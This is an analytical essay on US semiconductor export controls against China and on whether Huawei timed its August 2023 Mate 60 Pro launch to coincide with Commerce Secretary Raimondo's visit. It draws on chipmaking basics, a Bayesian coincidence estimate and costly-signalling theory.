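# Timed revelations of Chinese chip advances as signals against US export controls

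## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what do the technical terms mean?

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to slow China's progress in advanced semiconductors. These rules require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology to particular countries or firms, and the US government often refuses licences for the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, the Chinese electronics company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made processor of a kind the controls were meant to keep out of reach. Later Chinese chip announcements have also fallen close to meetings between the two governments. Whether Chinese firms choose such dates on purpose, and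 how much a new product shows about Chinese industry, depend partly on what the controls were for and partly on how chips are made.

### The controls of 2019 to 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with one company, Huawei, which it added to its Entity List in May 2019. The list names foreign companies and people who may receive US technology only under licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) described Huawei as the world's largest telecommunications equipment producer. It cited a criminal indictment that accused Huawei of obtaining financial services for Iran in breach of US sanctions and of obstructing the investigation. Commerce said it wanted to stop foreign companies from using American technology in ways that could harm US national security. Its stated reasons did not include semiconductors. The rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry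 and Security, 2019), also covered 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States and set a "presumption of denial", which means that applicants should expect a refusal, though BIS can still approve a particular case.

The listing left a large gap. Huawei designs its own processors through a subsidiary called HiSilicon, but it ordered the chips from foundries abroad, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The most important was TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan was not an American export, even if it was made with American machines. In May 2020 BIS extended its rules to cover such chips. Under the change, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, anyone sending Huawei a chip made abroad to its design on certain US equipment needed a licence. The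 title suggests that the aim was to stop Huawei from getting round the 2019 listing.

The May 2020 rule worked quickly. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and planned no shipments to it after 14 September, although Huawei had accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales the year before. The May rule covered chips that Huawei designed. In August, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced a BIS rule that also covered other companies' chips if they were made with US technology and Huawei was a party to the deal.

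That left Huawei with domestic suppliers, chiefly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's top chipmaker, which in 2020 was well behind TSMC. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited SMIC's dealings with Chinese military companies and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. The terms were looser than Huawei's because the presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres (nm) or below, a label for the more advanced generations of manufacturing. BIS would judge everything else case by case. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) said that SMIC still worked mainly at older generations and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production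 at 10nm. The official called the measure a "forward-looking technology redline".

The word "uniquely" narrowed the rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China* quotes the rule as naming extreme ultraviolet technology, which plainly belongs to the advanced generations. A machine that routinely prints older chips but can, with effort, print 7nm ones is much harder to describe as unique to 7nm. A listing was also not a full embargo. BIS reportedly licensed exports worth over $100 billion for Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

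In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting individual companies to restricting China as a whole. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on both the chips China could buy and the chips it could make. The rules required a licence to export powerful AI chips to China, including the A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI processors and pays foundries to manufacture them. They also required a licence for items going to any factory in China that produced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 16nm or 14nm and below, with separate thresholds for memory chips. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to give such factories any help. Because the licence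 requirement now depended on the factory as well as the tool, a US machine that could make both older and newer generations of chips needed a licence if it was bound for an advanced production line.

BIS gave military reasons for the rules, saying that China was using such chips for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, for military planning and for surveillance of its citizens. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that, at a briefing that month, BIS also tied the rules to a broader aim, citing a remark by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This standard differs from the 2020 red line, which was drawn at 10nm. A Chinese 7nm chip crosses that line, but it need not close the lead if TSMC and its American customers have moved on to something better. Much of the later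 disagreement about whether the controls failed comes from people applying one standard or the other without saying which.

Washington has added to the rules since 2023 and relaxed some of them, but their core remains. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had largely kept the October 2022 restrictions.

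### From wafer to package

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of nearly pure silicon, usually 300mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML, describes the next steps. The factory lays a thin film on the wafer and covers it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, lenses or mirrors shrink the image, and the coating changes where the light lands. Developing and etching then turn the image into physical channels, and the factory fires ions into parts of the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The cycle repeats for every layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres.

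A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A wafer may hold thousands of small dies or only a few dozen large ones. Each die goes onto a base that carries signals in and out, and a metal lid on top spreads the heat. The result is called a packaged chip. The whole process can take more than three months, so if a phone goes on sale in late August, the factory probably started making its processor in the spring or earlier.

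Manufacturers sort their processes into generations called nodes, with names such as 14nm, 7nm and 5nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, but the number no longer measures any one feature. *EUV lithography*, published by the Belgian research institute imec, reports that fine metal lines at the 7nm node repeat every 36 to 40nm, more than five times the figure in the name.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 30 of them work, the yield is 50%, and each good die costs twice what it would at a perfect yield. A speck of dust ruins the die it lands on, so the same number of specks spoils a larger share of big dies than of small ones. AI processors are bigger than phone processors, so a factory's yield on a phone chip is a poor guide to its yield on an AI chip.

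AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor dies in the same package. A company with 1,000 working AI processors but only enough HBM for 600 can finish only 600 of them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes HBM as critical for AI applications. The United States did not restrict HBM sales to China as a whole until December 2024.

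### Reaching 7nm without EUV

Two kinds of lithography machine matter for the controls. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light, which draws much finer lines. An ASML spokesperson once compared the two to a thick marker and a fine ballpoint, according to Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker*. Chinese factories have DUV machines but cannot buy EUV machines because the Dutch government has blocked their export. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* counts this decision among the controls with a real effect on China. The newsletter ChinaTalk traces the ban to American pressure in 2019, when the Commerce Department reasoned that EUV was what made high-volume 7nm production possible.

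Many people wrongly concluded from this that China could not make 7nm chips at all. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by James, pointed out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products with DUV alone. James was writing for TechInsights, which buys electronic products, takes them apart and analyses the chips inside.

The method is called multiple patterning. A 193nm machine reaches its physical limit at 40nm lines with 40nm gaps, according to *7nm Lithography Choices*, an early 2016 survey in Semiconductor Engineering. One exposure can therefore place lines no closer than 80nm from centre to centre, but the 7nm generation needs about half that spacing, so the factory splits the pattern across several exposures. It prints and etches some of the lines, coats the wafer again, and uses a second mask to print the lines in between. In practice, two rounds reduce the spacing by about 30%, from 80nm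 to 56nm. That is still too wide, so a 7nm layer may take three rounds. A variant needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory deposits material along both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls. Doing this twice turns one line into four. Further exposures then have to cut the long parallel lines into circuits.

Each extra pass through the scanner reduces the number of wafers it can finish in an hour. Early 7nm chips needed three or four passes for a few critical layers, according to ChinaTalk. A modern DUV machine, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, handles 295 wafers an hour, but if a layer takes four passes, it completes that layer on only about 74. Levenson, the editor of *Microlithography World*, said an older model's output would fall from more than 4,000 wafers a day to 2,000 or fewer once each layer took two exposures. ASML projected that a whole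 7nm chip would take 34 lithography steps with DUV and 9 with EUV. The company had EUV machines to sell and made the projection before EUV was ready for mass production, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but it is not disputed that DUV requires more steps.

Extra passes lower the yield because each one must align precisely with the earlier ones, and small losses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each lithography step spoils 1% of the dies. After 9 steps about 91% survive, and after 34 steps about 71%. Real losses are less regular than this, and they fall as a factory gains experience.

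None of this sets a fixed limit on how small a node DUV can produce. James thought SMIC could use multiple patterning to reach 5nm and potentially 3nm, with lower yields and higher costs that the Chinese state might accept for the sake of self-sufficiency. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* gives a more pessimistic account of the drawbacks, citing Intel's troubles with its 10nm process, but also reports that repeated DUV exposure can reach 7nm and is the only route open to Chinese factories.

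### Capability and capacity

Capability is the ability to make a chip at all, while capacity is how many a producer can make in a given time. A single product provides very little information about capacity.

One working phone is enough to prove capability. Laboratories check this by doing a teardown, which means opening the product and examining its chips to find out who made them and by what process. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* explains that examining a SMIC chip showed features small enough to count as 7nm, along with the materials and shape of the structures, but could not identify the machines that made them. A teardown also cannot show how many faulty chips the factory threw away.

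Anyone estimating Chinese chip output needs several numbers, all of which a company can keep secret. In an invented example, a factory finishes 1,000 wafers a month with 60 AI dies on each. At a yield of 50%, it has 30,000 good dies. If each AI chip uses two dies, that is enough for 15,000 chips, but if the company can get HBM for only 10,000, it ships 10,000. If the yield falls to 20%, the factory has 12,000 good dies, enough for 6,000 chips, and memory no longer limits output. A modest error in the yield changes the estimate a lot.

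US officials soon relied on this distinction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that her department had no "evidence that they can manufacture 7nm at scale". Van Gerven, in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, replied that a 7nm-class chip from SMIC should not have been a surprise, since DUV can reach that node and Chinese firms had only recently lost access to the necessary machines. He considered SMIC's capacity and yield unclear. The two statements are compatible. Raimondo's is weaker than it may sound, because one would expect no evidence of large volumes a few weeks after a launch, whether or not they were coming.

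Even a well-stocked launch would not have shown how many dies the factory could make each month. A company can store dies for months before it puts a product on sale, so the number of phones in shops during the first weeks also depends on the stockpile.

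## Was the Mate 60 Pro launch timed for Raimondo's visit?

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on Tuesday 29 August 2023, the third day of a four-day trip to China by Gina Raimondo, whose department enforces the chip controls. It is disputed whether either Huawei or the Chinese government arranged the overlap, and the public evidence that either did is thinner than much of the commentary at the time suggested.

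### The visit and the sale

Both governments announced the trip on 22 August. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that day that Raimondo would be in Beijing and Shanghai from 27 to 30 August, so anyone at Huawei who wanted to match her dates had a week's public notice. On 28 August she met the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, according to IRIA's *US Commerce Secretary Raimondo visits China, calls for stable relations*. She also met Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bogusz's *Dialogue to maintain dialogue* (2023) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a working group on commercial issues, with export controls among its subjects. A photograph in Radio Free Asia's *US's Gina Raimondo concludes China visit on mixed notes* (2023) shows her still holding meetings in Beijing on 29 August. She finished the trip the next day in Shanghai, where Caixin Global (2023) photographed her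 visit to Disneyland.

Huawei began selling the phone on its website after noon on 29 August, with no press conference or advertising. It cost 6,999 yuan, about $960, and sold out within minutes, according to Jiemian News' *Huawei's Mate60 Pro sells out before launch*. Jiemian's reporters called several Huawei distributors, and none had the phone yet. The industry had expected a launch event about two weeks later, and TechNode (2023), which covers Chinese technology companies, reported that Huawei had never before sold an annual flagship ahead of its launch event. Full online sales began at 18:08 on 3 September. One online commentator put sales and pre-orders at nearly 800,000 by 1 September, a figure TechNode reported without confirming.

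The thin stock and uninformed distributors suggest that Huawei launched the phone quickly, but chips take months to make, so SMIC must have been producing the processor well before either government announced the trip. The visit could have influenced only the date online sales began, which Huawei was free to choose once it had phones to sell.

### The processor Huawei did not name

Phone makers usually advertise their processors, but the Taiwanese article *華為最新旗艦 Mate 60 Pro 突然開賣,中國實測確實為 5G 手機* pointed out that Huawei's letter to customers and its product page did not mention the processor, only strong performance. Huawei also did not say whether the phone supported 5G. This was sensitive because US restrictions had forced the company back to 4G phones in 2021, and its previous flagship, released in March 2023, was still a 4G model.

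Buyers worked out the answer themselves. In a test described in the same article, a reviewer on the video site Bilibili measured the phone's download speed at about 500 megabits per second, level with an iPhone 14 Pro on 5G. To rule out a very fast 4G connection, the reviewer asked the network operator to switch off 5G for that SIM card. The speed dropped to about a third, so the phone had been using 5G. A benchmarking app identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, one of Huawei's own phone chips. The phone scored slightly higher than the iPhone 12 Pro, a 2020 model, and about a quarter lower than the iPhone 14 Pro. People who opened the phone found "CN" printed on the chip, which, according to TiPost's *Three Mysteries of New Huawei Mate 60 Pro Phone*, meant that a factory in mainland China had made it. They still could not tell which process the factory had used, because some software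 reported 5nm but few specialists believed it.

TechInsights supplied the missing measurements in early September. Its engineers recognised SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die and measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the silicon fins that carry current through each transistor, and the lowest layers of wiring. The structures were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than the 5nm structures TechInsights had seen elsewhere. The team concluded that SMIC had used its second-generation 7nm process, which it calls N+2.

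The Mate 60 Pro's processor die measured 107 square millimetres, close to the 105 of its predecessor, the Kirin 9000. But TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 at 5nm, before US rules cut Huawei off, and that process fits more circuitry into the same area than the one used for the newer chip. Huawei's designers had therefore built a competitive phone around a chip with less room for transistors than the one it replaced. That was creditable engineering, but Huawei had still gone back a generation in manufacturing since 2020.

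If Huawei had arranged the teardown, that would matter a good deal to the question of motive. Global Voices (2023) reports that it did, to prove that the chip was Chinese. In its own account, TechInsights mentions no such request and describes a rush to analyse the phone for its market, which fits its ordinary business of selling such reports to subscribers. In the week before, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reported that the company's engineers were examining the phone to find out whether it could use 5G. Without better support, the claim that Huawei commissioned the work should carry little weight.

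Many people expected Huawei to explain the chip at its autumn launch event on 25 September. *Huawei sets September 25 for new product launch* (Che), which covered the announcement of the event eleven days earlier, described hopes that it would "shed light" on the processor. Millions watched online as Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, presented a tablet, a television, a gold watch and a car. He said that the company was working overtime to make more Mate 60 phones, but that "today, we will not introduce" them (CNN, 2023). At the end, people on stage waved Mate 60 phones and sang a Hong Kong rock song about Nelson Mandela's struggles.

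Ben Sin, a technology reviewer, told CNN that the silence was "almost like defiance". Bryan Ma of the research firm IDC gave more ordinary reasons in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He said the phone was politically sensitive, customers had already had it for weeks, and Huawei had many other products to fit into two hours. Both could be right. The silence would be consistent with a wish to embarrass Washington by leaving the announcement to a foreign laboratory, and also with a fear of new sanctions on Huawei's supplier.

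### Why 29 August?

Huawei gave its official explanation in a letter to users on the day of the sale. It said that total shipments of Mate phones had reached 100 million and that it was marking the occasion by letting some customers have the new model early, under what it called a Pioneer Program. A Korean correspondent in Beijing asked the press office for more detail and reported its reply in Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei*. The office said that Huawei had planned to release the phone when shipments reached 100 million, but could not predict the day and so could not advertise it.

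This explanation accounts for the lack of publicity better than the others do. But only Huawei can count its shipments. The total had built up over ten years, and no outsider could have objected if the company had declared the milestone a week earlier or later. The correspondent found it more persuasive that Huawei was answering Raimondo, but gave no evidence beyond the coincidence and the way Chinese state media had presented it.

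Huawei's behaviour the following spring gives its account some support. On 18 April 2024 it put another flagship, the Pura 70, on sale without a press conference, again under the name Pioneer Program. The day was the twelfth anniversary of the first phone in that series, according to Pandaily's *Huawei Pura 70 Sold Out in One Minute*. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had left China nine days before, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken arrived on the 24th. Huawei is evidently willing to hold surprise sales on company anniversaries even when no senior American official is visiting. But the 2024 sale is weaker evidence about 2023 than it looks, because the first surprise sale had sold out in minutes, which gave Huawei a commercial reason to repeat the method whatever its original motive.

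The most obvious commercial explanation is that Huawei wanted to get ahead of Apple, which was due to present the iPhone 15 on 12 September. A phone already in the news and in customers' hands would take attention and perhaps sales from the iPhone. *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023), published on 30 August by the Communist Party-backed Global Times, mostly celebrates the phone as a rebuff to Raimondo. Near the end, it cites industry observers who thought Huawei had brought the phone forward from an event in mid-to-late September, perhaps to get in ahead of Apple. The newspaper was keen to promote the political reading and had no need to print a commercial one, so the passage is more credible than it would be in a Huawei press release.

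How far Huawei brought the sale forward is uncertain. Deutsche Welle's *华为新手机安的什么"芯"？* (2023) reports that Huawei originally planned to launch the phone in Shanghai on 12 September, the same day as Apple's launch. Global Voices gives 25 September. Huawei had published no date, so both dates come from industry talk. If the plan was 12 September, selling early gave Huawei a two-week lead over Apple instead of a same-day launch, which makes commercial sense. TechNode reported another reason for the hurry, that Huawei was reacting to leaks about the phone.

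Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggested in *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) that Huawei might have hurried the phone out to persuade Chinese officials that leading-edge manufacturing deserved money from a $40 billion chip investment fund the state was setting up. The launch would then have been aimed at those officials rather than at Raimondo. Schneider thought it more likely that the phone was ready, since Huawei is a serious company and would lose more than it gained from a stunt that ended after a few thousand phones.

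These motives could all have operated together, but some explain the exact day better than others. Apple's event was a reason to start selling before 12 September, and leaks were a reason to start soon, but neither favours the 29th over the 24th or the 31st. The visit favours a sale between the 27th and the 30th. The shipment total would explain the exact day if it could be trusted. The case for a deliberate snub therefore depends heavily on how surprising it is that the launch fell during the visit.

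### Did Huawei choose the date, or did the state?

Schneider argued that the launch was a deliberate snub, agreeing with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism and called it an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo". He pointed to the open crowing after the phone went on sale. Chinese officials often ask Washington to protect the atmosphere of the relationship, and the government controls state media and can restrain social media. Schneider wrote that if the government had disapproved of the launch or worried about the insult, the public would never have seen such crowing.

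The word "orchestrated" can cover three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that Huawei picked the date because of the visit, that the government told Huawei to pick it, and that the government exploited the date once the phone was on sale.

Chinese state media and social media users exploited the timing. On 30 August, while Raimondo was still in China, Global Times quoted internet users who called the phone the "best souvenir" for her. Its editorial the same day described Huawei's return after three years as proof that American pressure had failed. A Weibo account affiliated with a state television station posted a photograph of Raimondo with a watermark claiming it was taken with a Mate 60 Pro. The topic drew more than 200 million views, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Global Voices found that by mid-September social media users were sharing mock advertisements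 with Raimondo as Huawei's "brand ambassador", and one widely shared post said that fans had rented advertising space for them. China Daily's editorial *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023) linked the timing to both Raimondo's visit and the iPhone.

Schneider's argument is good evidence that the government did not mind, but much weaker evidence that it gave an order. An editor can write a triumphant editorial in an afternoon, and a nationalist newspaper had an obvious reason to write one whether or not anyone had planned the timing. The Global Times editorial even allowed for the possibility that the timing was accidental. Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone* translates it as saying that the launch carried a deep meaning for many Chinese people "regardless of Huawei's intentions".

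The state newspapers also seem to have known little about the phone. Global Times wrote on 30 August that a domestic 5G chip would be a significant step "if true". On 5 September, after TechInsights' findings had begun to circulate, China Daily was still repeating a guess that Huawei had used old TSMC chips from storage, and it warned that it might be too early to treat the phone as proof of lasting capability. If the government had planned the launch as a demonstration against export controls, its own newspapers would probably have been better informed. This is only modest evidence against central planning, because officials might have withheld information from editors on purpose, and propaganda departments do not always know what industrial ministries are doing.

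No leaked instruction, official's account or Huawei document has surfaced showing that officials ordered the launch date. Huawei could also have chosen the date for its own reasons and told officials, who saw no cause to object. Schneider's point about state media fits both explanations equally well.

The evidence that Huawei chose the launch date with Raimondo in mind is circumstantial. The company had a motive, because her department had nearly destroyed its phone business. It also had a week's notice of the visit and full control over its website, and it knew that Chinese customers would enjoy the timing. Bloomberg reported that many people in China assumed the timing was deliberate. George Koo, a retired business consultant, wrote in Asia Times that Huawei had "apparently" moved the launch to match the visit, but he gave no source. American reporters disagreed about the timing. *Why U.S.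 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone 'incredibly disturbing'* (Lim, 2023), published in Fortune, said the launch had fallen "coincidentally" during her trip.

### The J-20 and Robert Gates

Some of the internet users quoted by Global Times recalled the first flight of China's new J-20 stealth fighter on 11 January 2011, which took place while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to repair relations between the two armed forces. The comparison is popular because it seems to show a Chinese habit of timing such displays for American visits. But people who studied the J-20 case closely could not agree on what had happened, even though it is better documented than Huawei's.

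Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the flight. Hu replied that it had nothing to do with the visit and that the military had planned it beforehand, and Gates told reporters that he took Hu "at his word", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pure Coincidence*. But a Pentagon official said that none of the civilians at the meeting seemed to have known about the flight until the US side brought it up, according to Radio Free Asia's *Stealth Test Flight Confirmed*. Three days after the flight, Gates spoke in Tokyo of a "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders. He grouped it with China's 2007 anti-satellite test and a 2009 confrontation at sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011).

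Outside experts disagreed about whether China had timed its 2011 aircraft test for Gates's visit. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011), said that engineers at local factories had more say over test dates than politicians, and that senior leaders might well not have known the date. Abraham Denmark of the Center for New American Security thought that China must have understood the political signal, since the military had rolled the aircraft out in public view, but that Hu might not have known the exact date. China had no equivalent of the White House staff who check military activities for diplomatic side effects.

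Collins and Erickson (2011), in *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter*, describe reports on Chinese military websites that Xi Jinping, then the expected next president, sat in the cockpit in Chengdu on 10 January, and that clouds then forced the crew to cancel a flight. Collins and Erickson inferred that Hu must have known the aircraft was ready, but probably not when it would fly. If the reports are right, it is also less likely that someone specifically chose the 11th for the flight. The flight could still have been timed for Gates's visit, because he had arrived on the 9th and would have been in China on either day.

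Collins and Erickson noticed that the flight took place on 11 January, the same date as China's anti-satellite test in 2007 and its first missile-defence test in 2010. If the crew had meant to fly on the 10th, cloudy weather caused this match, even though three military firsts on the same date look deliberate.

The J-20 is therefore a poor precedent for claiming that Beijing directs such events from the top. It does show that Chinese organisations will go ahead with a provocative display during an American visit, or at least will not postpone one. Huawei also had more control over its timing, which counts against it. The date of a test flight depends partly on the weather and on whether the aircraft is ready, but nothing comparable forced Huawei to start an online sale on a particular day. If it had wanted to avoid offending Raimondo, it could have waited until she went home on Wednesday.

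### How surprising is the coincidence?

One way to judge whether the timing was a coincidence is to estimate how often a launch would fall during an American official's visit by chance. Bloomberg's *US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Will Visit China Next Week* counted her as the fourth cabinet-level visitor since June 2023. Blinken was there on 18 and 19 June, Yellen from 6 to 9 July, and John Kerry, the president's climate envoy, from 16 to 19 July. With Raimondo's four days, that makes 14 of the 92 days from June to August, or 15%. Leaving out Kerry, who had no part in trade or technology policy, gives 10 days, or 11%. The round figure assumed here is a 10% chance that a launch date chosen without regard to American visitors would fall during a visit.

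The answer also depends on how likely a deliberate date seemed beforehand. If someone who knew Huawei's history but not the date of the sale would have put the chance at 20%, they would expect Huawei to time 20 out of 100 launches like this one for a visit and to ignore visits in the other 80. All 20 timed launches would fall during a visit, as would 8 of the others by luck. Of those 28 launches, 20 are deliberate, so seeing a launch during a visit raises the probability that it was timed from 20% to about 71%. With a starting estimate of 50%, there would be 50 deliberate cases and 5 lucky ones, and the probability would rise to about 91%.

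This is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the starting probability and *c* is the chance of a coincidence, the revised probability is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*). This assumes that a deliberately chosen date was certain to fall within the visit.

Both results depend on the 10% figure, which assumes that if Huawei was not thinking about visitors, it was equally likely to launch on any day of the summer. But if Huawei wanted to launch before Apple without giving up too much preparation, it might have considered only the three weeks before 12 September. Raimondo was in China for 4 of those 21 days, so the chance of the launch coinciding with her visit by luck was about 19%. With that figure, the 20% starting probability rises to only 57%.

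A larger problem is that people decided what counted as a coincidence after seeing the launch date. Nobody had said in advance that only a launch between 27 and 30 August would count as a snub. Commentators could also have read a launch the day before Raimondo landed, or the day after she left, as a message to her. Global Voices placed the sale just after she had finished in Beijing and still reported the theory that it was a protest. If any date during a visit or within three days of one would have attracted the same reading, then 36 of the summer's 92 days qualify, or 39%. A starting probability of 20% that the launch was timed for her visit now rises only to 39%, and one of 50% rises to 72%.

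| What counts as a coincidence | Chance by luck | Result from 20% | Result from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinken, Yellen or Raimondo in China | about 10% | 71% | 91% |
| The same, with Kerry | 15% | 62% | 87% |
| Raimondo in China, if the sale had to come in the three weeks before Apple's event | 19% | 57% | 84% |
| Any day during a visit or within three days of one | 39% | 39% | 72% |

The bottom row understates the case for a snub in one respect, because the phone went on sale during the visit, not just near it. It overstates the case in another by counting only visits, when commentators could have linked the launch to many other occasions, including American rule changes, national holidays and rivals' launches. Reporters also noticed that the 25 September event fell on the second anniversary of Meng Wanzhou's return to China. Meng, Huawei's chief financial officer, had spent nearly three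 years under house arrest in Canada on an American extradition request.

Huawei's launch dates also matched those of Oppo, another Chinese phone maker, though this attracted far less interest abroad. Oppo launched a folding phone, the Find N3 Flip, on 29 August, the day of Huawei's surprise sale. When that phone went on sale on 8 September, Huawei unveiled two more models. TechNode, which reported both matches, said some analysts suspected Huawei of picking the dates for their marketing value. If matching dates proved intent, the case that Huawei was trying to spoil Oppo's launch would be stronger than the case that it was trying to embarrass Raimondo, because two dates matched Oppo's and only one matched her visit.

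The starting probability is also open to argument. Huawei's apparent liking for pointed dates is a reason to set it above 20%. A reason to set it lower is that Huawei could choose such dates with Apple, Oppo or a company anniversary in mind, as well as an American visitor. If the starting probability for a cabinet visit were only 5%, and the chance of coincidence 10%, the result would be about 34%. On the public evidence, a person could reasonably put the probability that Huawei chose the day for the visit anywhere from about a third to well over two thirds. The calculation does not separately support the claim that the government ordered the timing, because an order from Beijing and a decision in Huawei's marketing department would have produced the same date.

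## What can revealing a chip prove to a rival government?

Raimondo's department could learn about Chinese chips only from the phone itself, not from its release date, whether or not Huawei chose 29 August with her in mind. Economists and political scientists have long studied the problem of when to believe someone who has a reason to exaggerate.

### Signals that a weaker party could not afford

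*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell before hiring whether an applicant is productive. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. The employer can use education to identify those who are, even if it doesn't make them more productive, as long as productive people need less money, time or effort to get it.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group only ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers would have to spend *y* for that raise, so they don't qualify if *y* is above 1. More productive workers would spend *y*/2, so they qualify if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore lets the employer tell the groups apart.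 If the requirement were half a unit, everyone would meet it and the employer would learn nothing.

Spence adds in a footnote that the cost of a signal may vary with one ability but not another. This matters for chips. Suppose, in invented figures, that a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 phone dies. A factory with a 50% yield gets 250 good dies at $40 each, and a factory with a 20% yield gets 100 at $100 each. The weaker factory's customer pays $60 more per phone, or $60 million more for a million phones, which is small for Huawei, whose annual revenue ChinaTalk put at nearly $100 billion. If Huawei thought it was worth $500 million to convince Washington that SMIC was strong, the extra cost would deter it only if it had to sell more than about 8 million phones, or about 17 million if the state paid half the extra cost. And if a $960 phone still made a profit with the more expensive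 chip, no number of sales would distinguish the two factories.

If a factory cannot make 7nm chips at all, however, no subsidy would let it put one in a phone. Spence borrowed a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis between signals, which the sender can alter, and indices, which the sender cannot. The transistor spacing in a finished chip is close to an index. Huawei could leave the processor out of its advertising, but it could not make widely spaced transistors measure as closely spaced ones.

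Governments can rarely check a rival's technology as easily as they could check Huawei's phone. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) uses the strategist Edward Luttwak's term "black boxes" for advanced weapons in peacetime. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull, but the American technology was far better. Anyone with 6,999 yuan could buy Huawei's phone and open it, but outsiders could not inspect SMIC's factory. A working chip does not by itself show that a factory can mass-produce it. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes about semiconductors, joked to ChinaTalk that "anyone" could get a PhD to build a 2nm chip atom by atom.

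### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied costly signalling to governments. A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a commitment that the public at home will punish them for breaking. The paper is about signalling a state's interests, meaning what it cares about enough to fight for, rather than its strength.

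If SMIC was throwing away four dies in five and Beijing was covering the losses, the phone would be good evidence of Beijing's determination, though poor evidence of SMIC's efficiency. That determination matters because American controls work partly by raising China's costs. But American officials could not see the losses, so the losses could not persuade them that Beijing was willing to pay.

A chip factory is easier to see, and the money spent on it can also serve as a signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's list: costs the sender must pay in future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, and costs it has already paid but can recover by doing what it signalled. A factory is mostly the second kind, because its owner can recover the money only by making and selling chips. In Quek's experiments, even low recoverable costs made a sender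 more credible, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high. The experiments concerned whether a sender would keep its word. By analogy, a new factory is good evidence that China means to keep making advanced chips, but it does not show how many of them will work.

A chip factory also adds to China's strength, even if it doesn't persuade a rival government of anything. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) makes a similar point about mobilisation, which costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects, but not in models that include only one. A government should therefore not assume that the expense of a rival's factories rules out a bluff.

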